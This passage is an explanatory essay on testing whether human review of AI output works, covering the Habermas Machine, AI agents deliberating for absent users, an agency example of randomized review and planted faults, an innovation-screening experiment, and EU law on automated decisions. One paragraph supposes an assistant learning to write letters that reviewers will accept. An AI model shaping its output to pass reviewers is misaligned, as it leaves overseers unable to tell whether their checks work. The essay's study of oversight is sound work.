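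Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that combines predicted approval with several live human steps. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, typically of five people:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
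2. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this to produce several winners.
3. The people rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
4. Each person writes a critique of it, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.
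5. The people rank the revised statements and then say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This comparison had no critique stage, so the machine worked only from the written opinions. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, reports that the simulated election in the second step contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. That supports part of the redundancy argument, because much of the endorsement resulted from predicted votes, before anyone cast a real one.

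None of the study's seven experiments was designed to test what the human ranking in the third step added, so its effect is unclear. The critiques had a clearer effect. In three experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have valued it more because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then saw came from a version of the machine that hadn't received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

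The critiques also led to statements that gave more weight to minority views. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appealed to the majority, which prompted objections from the minority. Whether the extra weight was an improvement depends on how much a group should concede to people who object.

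A critique works like a limited right to amend. A participant can raise a point that every statement left out, which she couldn't do by ranking them. But the machine still writes the new statements and filters them by predicted approval before she sees any. Its designers prevented exact duplicates but did nothing to ensure that the candidates represented a range of views. The later essay proposes showing people how the machine predicts they will rank the statements, so they can correct its predictions. It also warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

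Participants also had no say over the goal of maximizing endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Tessler and colleagues had already considered whether agreement is a desirable goal. They point out that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement.

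Written critiques may not be better than votes in general. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) compared AI answers revised using experts' written critiques with answers revised using only their votes. Both kinds of revision scored higher than the original answers, but the difference between the two kinds wasn't statistically significant. The critique-based version had the highest average score on 22 of 50 questions, the original on 18 and the vote-based version on 10. Votes sometimes led to better cuts. In one case, the vote-based revision shortened a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-based one kept much of the irrelevant material.

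### Letting AI take the human steps

If a system can predict people's rankings, it might also write their critiques. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stand in for participants in the Habermas Machine's process. They argue that a representative doesn't need to use the same words as the person, as long as the process leads to an equally good outcome for the participants. They conclude that training such representatives is feasible, but that doesn't show that the person adds nothing.

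Other evidence suggests that a short written opinion leaves a lot out. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used opinions on abortion from 42 people, each of whom also rated five statements. A language model scored the statements based on each person's written opinion, and its scores correlated only weakly with that person's ratings. The correlation rose when the model saw more of the opinion. The Habermas Machine's reward model should do better, since its developers trained it on people's rankings.

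Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public platform where AI agents deliberate for users who aren't present. An agent can either write an opinion from its stored memory of the user or interview the user about the topic first. Opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The results suggest that interviewing people about the topic brings out views that stored memory misses, although only 33 opinions came from interviews and variety is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

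Habermolt also gives its agents more control over the menu than participants had in the Habermas Machine. Any agent that finds an important position missing can add its own statement, which all the agents then rank. Users can edit what their agent wrote, but they often don't know that it has taken part. The platform therefore sends each user a weekly email about the one action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Because the judge compares each action with the agent's memory of the user, it may never pick an opinion that matches that memory but that the user no longer holds.

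## Testing whether a live choice works as a check

Suppose a design agency uses the same kind of assistant, and a team of reviewers decides which letters go out. For each of 1,000 client emails, the assistant proposes three letters and marks the one it ranks first. The team sends that letter in 900 cases, sends one of the others in 70 and rejects all three in 30, so it approves a letter 97% of the time.

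In 20 of the 1,000 cases, all three letters contain an error that would cost the agency $1,000. Rejecting a sound menu costs $20, because someone has to write a replacement, and reviewing costs $2 per email. Two teams with the same approval rate could have very different results:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Menus approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad menus rejected | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sound menus rejected | 14 | 29 |
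| Value of the rejections, minus review costs | $13,720 | −$1,580 |

Team B does barely better than a team that rejects 30 menus at random, which would catch 0.6 bad ones on average. The approval rate can't distinguish the two teams because it doesn't depend on which menus they reject. A lower rate wouldn't prove that a team was choosing carefully either, since Team B could reject 100 menus at random and look much stricter.

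### Replacing the team's decision at random

The most direct test is to send the first-ranked letter without asking the team in half of the cases, chosen at random, and compare the results with the other half. In a trial of 1,000 emails with Team A, the agency should expect ten damaging letters in the half without review and two in the half with it. If review made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But if the team caught just 30% of bad menus, the agency should expect seven damaging letters in the reviewed half, and a gap of three would arise by chance more than 60% of the time. A trial of this size can therefore detect a strong check but will probably miss a weak one.

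The agency can learn more from the same number of emails by having the team decide every case and tossing a coin only in the 100 where the team departs from the ranking. The coin would determine whether the client receives the first-ranked letter or the team's choice. In the other 900 cases the two are the same letter, so including them only adds noise. With Team A, about eight damaging letters would go out in the half where the coin selects the first-ranked letter, and none in the half where it selects the team's choice. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time.

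Both versions cost $8,000 because they let through about eight damaging letters that Team A would have stopped. The agency could instead ask a lawyer to compare the two choices without sending the worse one, but it would then rely on the lawyer's opinion rather than on what happened.

Randomizing also solves a problem with ordinary records, which don't show what a rejected proposal would have done. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the selective labels problem and sets out a way to compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI by randomly varying which cases come with an AI recommendation. The clients shouldn't know which letters a person reviewed, because that could change how they respond.

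The result can still mislead, because the assistant may have learned to write letters that a reviewer will accept. During a short trial, it will keep writing them even when nobody reviews them. If the agency then abolished the team and retrained the assistant, the letters could get worse in a way the trial did not measure.

People's behavior also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A trial in the first few months would have been misleading about the later years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments for people who see an algorithm's output repeatedly. At the agency, that means repeating the trial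 after the reviewers have handled a few thousand emails.

### Planting known faults

The agency can also slip 20 menus with known errors into a team's normal work and stop any that the team approves before they reach a client. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was a test of this kind. If Team A catches 16 of the 20, its true detection rate for such errors is probably between 58% and 92%. If Team B catches one, its rate is probably between 1% and 24%. Twenty menus are therefore enough to tell these two teams apart.

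The agency has to count needless rejections as well, because a team that rejected everything would catch every planted fault. It should also choose faults that a real assistant would produce. A manager who invents 20 faults will tend to invent ones she would notice herself, and the team will probably notice them too. Faults that got past reviewers and later caused a complaint are better test cases, though they still leave out faults that nobody has recognized.

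Planting 20 faults among 1,000 emails also doubles the share of bad menus from 2% to 4%. People miss more faults when faults are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the team may do better during the test than it normally does. An agency can avoid this difference by planting faults all year, which makes them part of the check.

Planted faults can also help with motivation. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI systems may become harder and more expensive as the systems become more reliable. A reviewer whose assistant makes one serious error a year has almost no chance to earn a bonus for catching one. Her employer could reward her for catching planted faults, though she might then look mainly for faults of that kind.

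### Counting the overrides that helped and harmed

An override is any case where the team departs from the assistant's first choice. Team A has 100 overrides. Of its 30 rejections, 16 prevented damage and 14 were needless. The other 70 times, it sent a lower-ranked letter. Suppose that letter did better than the first choice would have 20 times, worse 30 times and equally well 20 times. In all, 36 overrides helped, 44 did harm and 20 made no difference.

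Team A's overrides are worth $15,420 before the cost of reviewing, even though most of those that made a difference did harm. The 16 good rejections saved $16,000, while the needless ones cost $280. The lower-ranked picks lost another $300, if each better or worse letter made a difference of $30. The agency therefore shouldn't tell Team A to stop overriding based only on the count of helpful and harmful overrides.

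It would be useful to compare the team's overrides with random overrides made at the same rate. Most of the bail judges did no better than random. ExpertTest could also show whether the team uses information the assistant lacks, but not how much boundary regret the team's overrides avoid.

Override records also leave out the errors the team approved. Team B has 19 of these among its 970 approved menus. A lawyer who checked 100 of those menus at random would miss all 19 about one time in eight. Someone also has to judge what would have happened without each override. A manager who already knows that a client paid late may unfairly blame the letter.

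### Judging before seeing the ranking

In the fourth test, reviewers record their own choice before they see how the assistant ranks the letters, and make a final decision afterward. Suppose Team B's first choice matches the assistant's top-ranked letter in 400 cases and its final choice matches in 900. Seeing the ranking changed about half of the team's decisions, and the agency can compare the first and final choices to see which were better.

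If reviewers choose a letter before they see the ranking, their agreement with it is better evidence of a separate judgment than agreement afterward, but they may still share an error with the training judges. The assistant has also already chosen the three letters they choose from. People who have committed to an answer may defend it out of pride, so the agency should show the ranking first in a random half of cases for comparison.

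### An experiment with innovation screeners

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues measured how AI advice changes independent judgment. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. In 2024, they had 72 experts and 156 other screeners, mostly undergraduates, judge 48 entries chosen at random from the 531 in a competition on access to health care.

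Screeners could pass an entry or reject it on any of five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the entrants had built a prototype. The other two were partly matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Screeners had two and a half minutes per entry. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same recommendations and written reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

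| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Rejected, where the AI advised rejection on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Rejected, where the AI advised rejection on grounds of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The written reasons made a clear difference only on matters of opinion, where people had disagreed with the AI most. Overall, the AI's advice influenced experts about as much as the others. People who agreed with the AI weren't necessarily right, because it passed only 20 of the 48 entries, partly due to a strict cutoff that Lane and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

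Separate judges rated the quality of the entries. Without AI, the entries that screeners passed scored about 0.2 points higher for impact than those they rejected. The gap was about 0.35 with AI recommendations alone and 0.29 when the recommendations came with reasons. So the advice made screeners less independent but better at telling strong entries from weak ones.

Later versions of the paper are less favorable to the written reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that people did better with either kind of AI help than alone, but that adding reasons to the recommendations made people more likely to follow the AI without improving the quality of their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version only the recommendations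 without reasons improved decisions. The reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against a flawed recommendation, and led screeners to reject more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

Lane and colleagues' figures don't fully support their further suggestion that screeners who engaged more, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to override factual rejections that came with reasons. Without AI, screeners who clicked more passed fewer of these entries. When rejections came with reasons, this link nearly disappeared, but more clicking still didn't go with more passing.

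These comparisons measure how AI advice affects people. To find out what the people add, MIT Solve would also need to compare the screeners' choices with the 20 entries the AI would have passed alone. In interviews afterward, several screeners suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Lane and colleagues think this could protect independent judgment but take more time and effort.

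### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

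A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA's score would be preparation for that decision, and Article 22 wouldn't cover it.

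The court saw a risk that companies could get around the law this way. It noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must then comply with Article 22, as well as the lender.

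Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

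These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

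### How the law compares with the tests

Whether the SCHUFA ruling applies depends on how strongly a score influences a decision, and the ruling sets no percentage threshold. A bank that follows a score 97% of the time may be relying on it heavily, or its staff may reach the same conclusions without it. Hiding the score in a random share of cases would help show which. In the MIT Solve experiment, agreement with the AI rose from 54% to 75% when screeners saw its recommendations and reasons, so the advice influenced them.

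But less reliance doesn't mean better review. If Team B overrode the assistant at random in half of all cases, it would rely on the assistant much less and make worse decisions.

Article 14 is mainly about what reviewers are able to do. Team B could have good training, a warning about automation bias and a reject button that it uses 30 times, and still catch only one bad menu in 20. The article sets no detection rate, though results from planted faults would be useful evidence of whether oversight is effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for meaningful human control that help explain the difference between what reviewers can do and what they catch. Tracking requires the system's behavior to respond to a person's reasons. Tracing requires that someone who understood the system and could influence it is responsible for what it did. Article 14 does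 more to secure tracing than tracking, which is what most of the tests measure.

The law comes closest to requiring separate judgment in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. With some exceptions, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but both may already know the system's result.

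The tests can also miss harm to the people human review is meant to protect. A bank that compares defaults with and without review will detect loans it shouldn't have made, but not reliable borrowers it refused, who are among the people Article 22 protects. To measure the harm to them, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.
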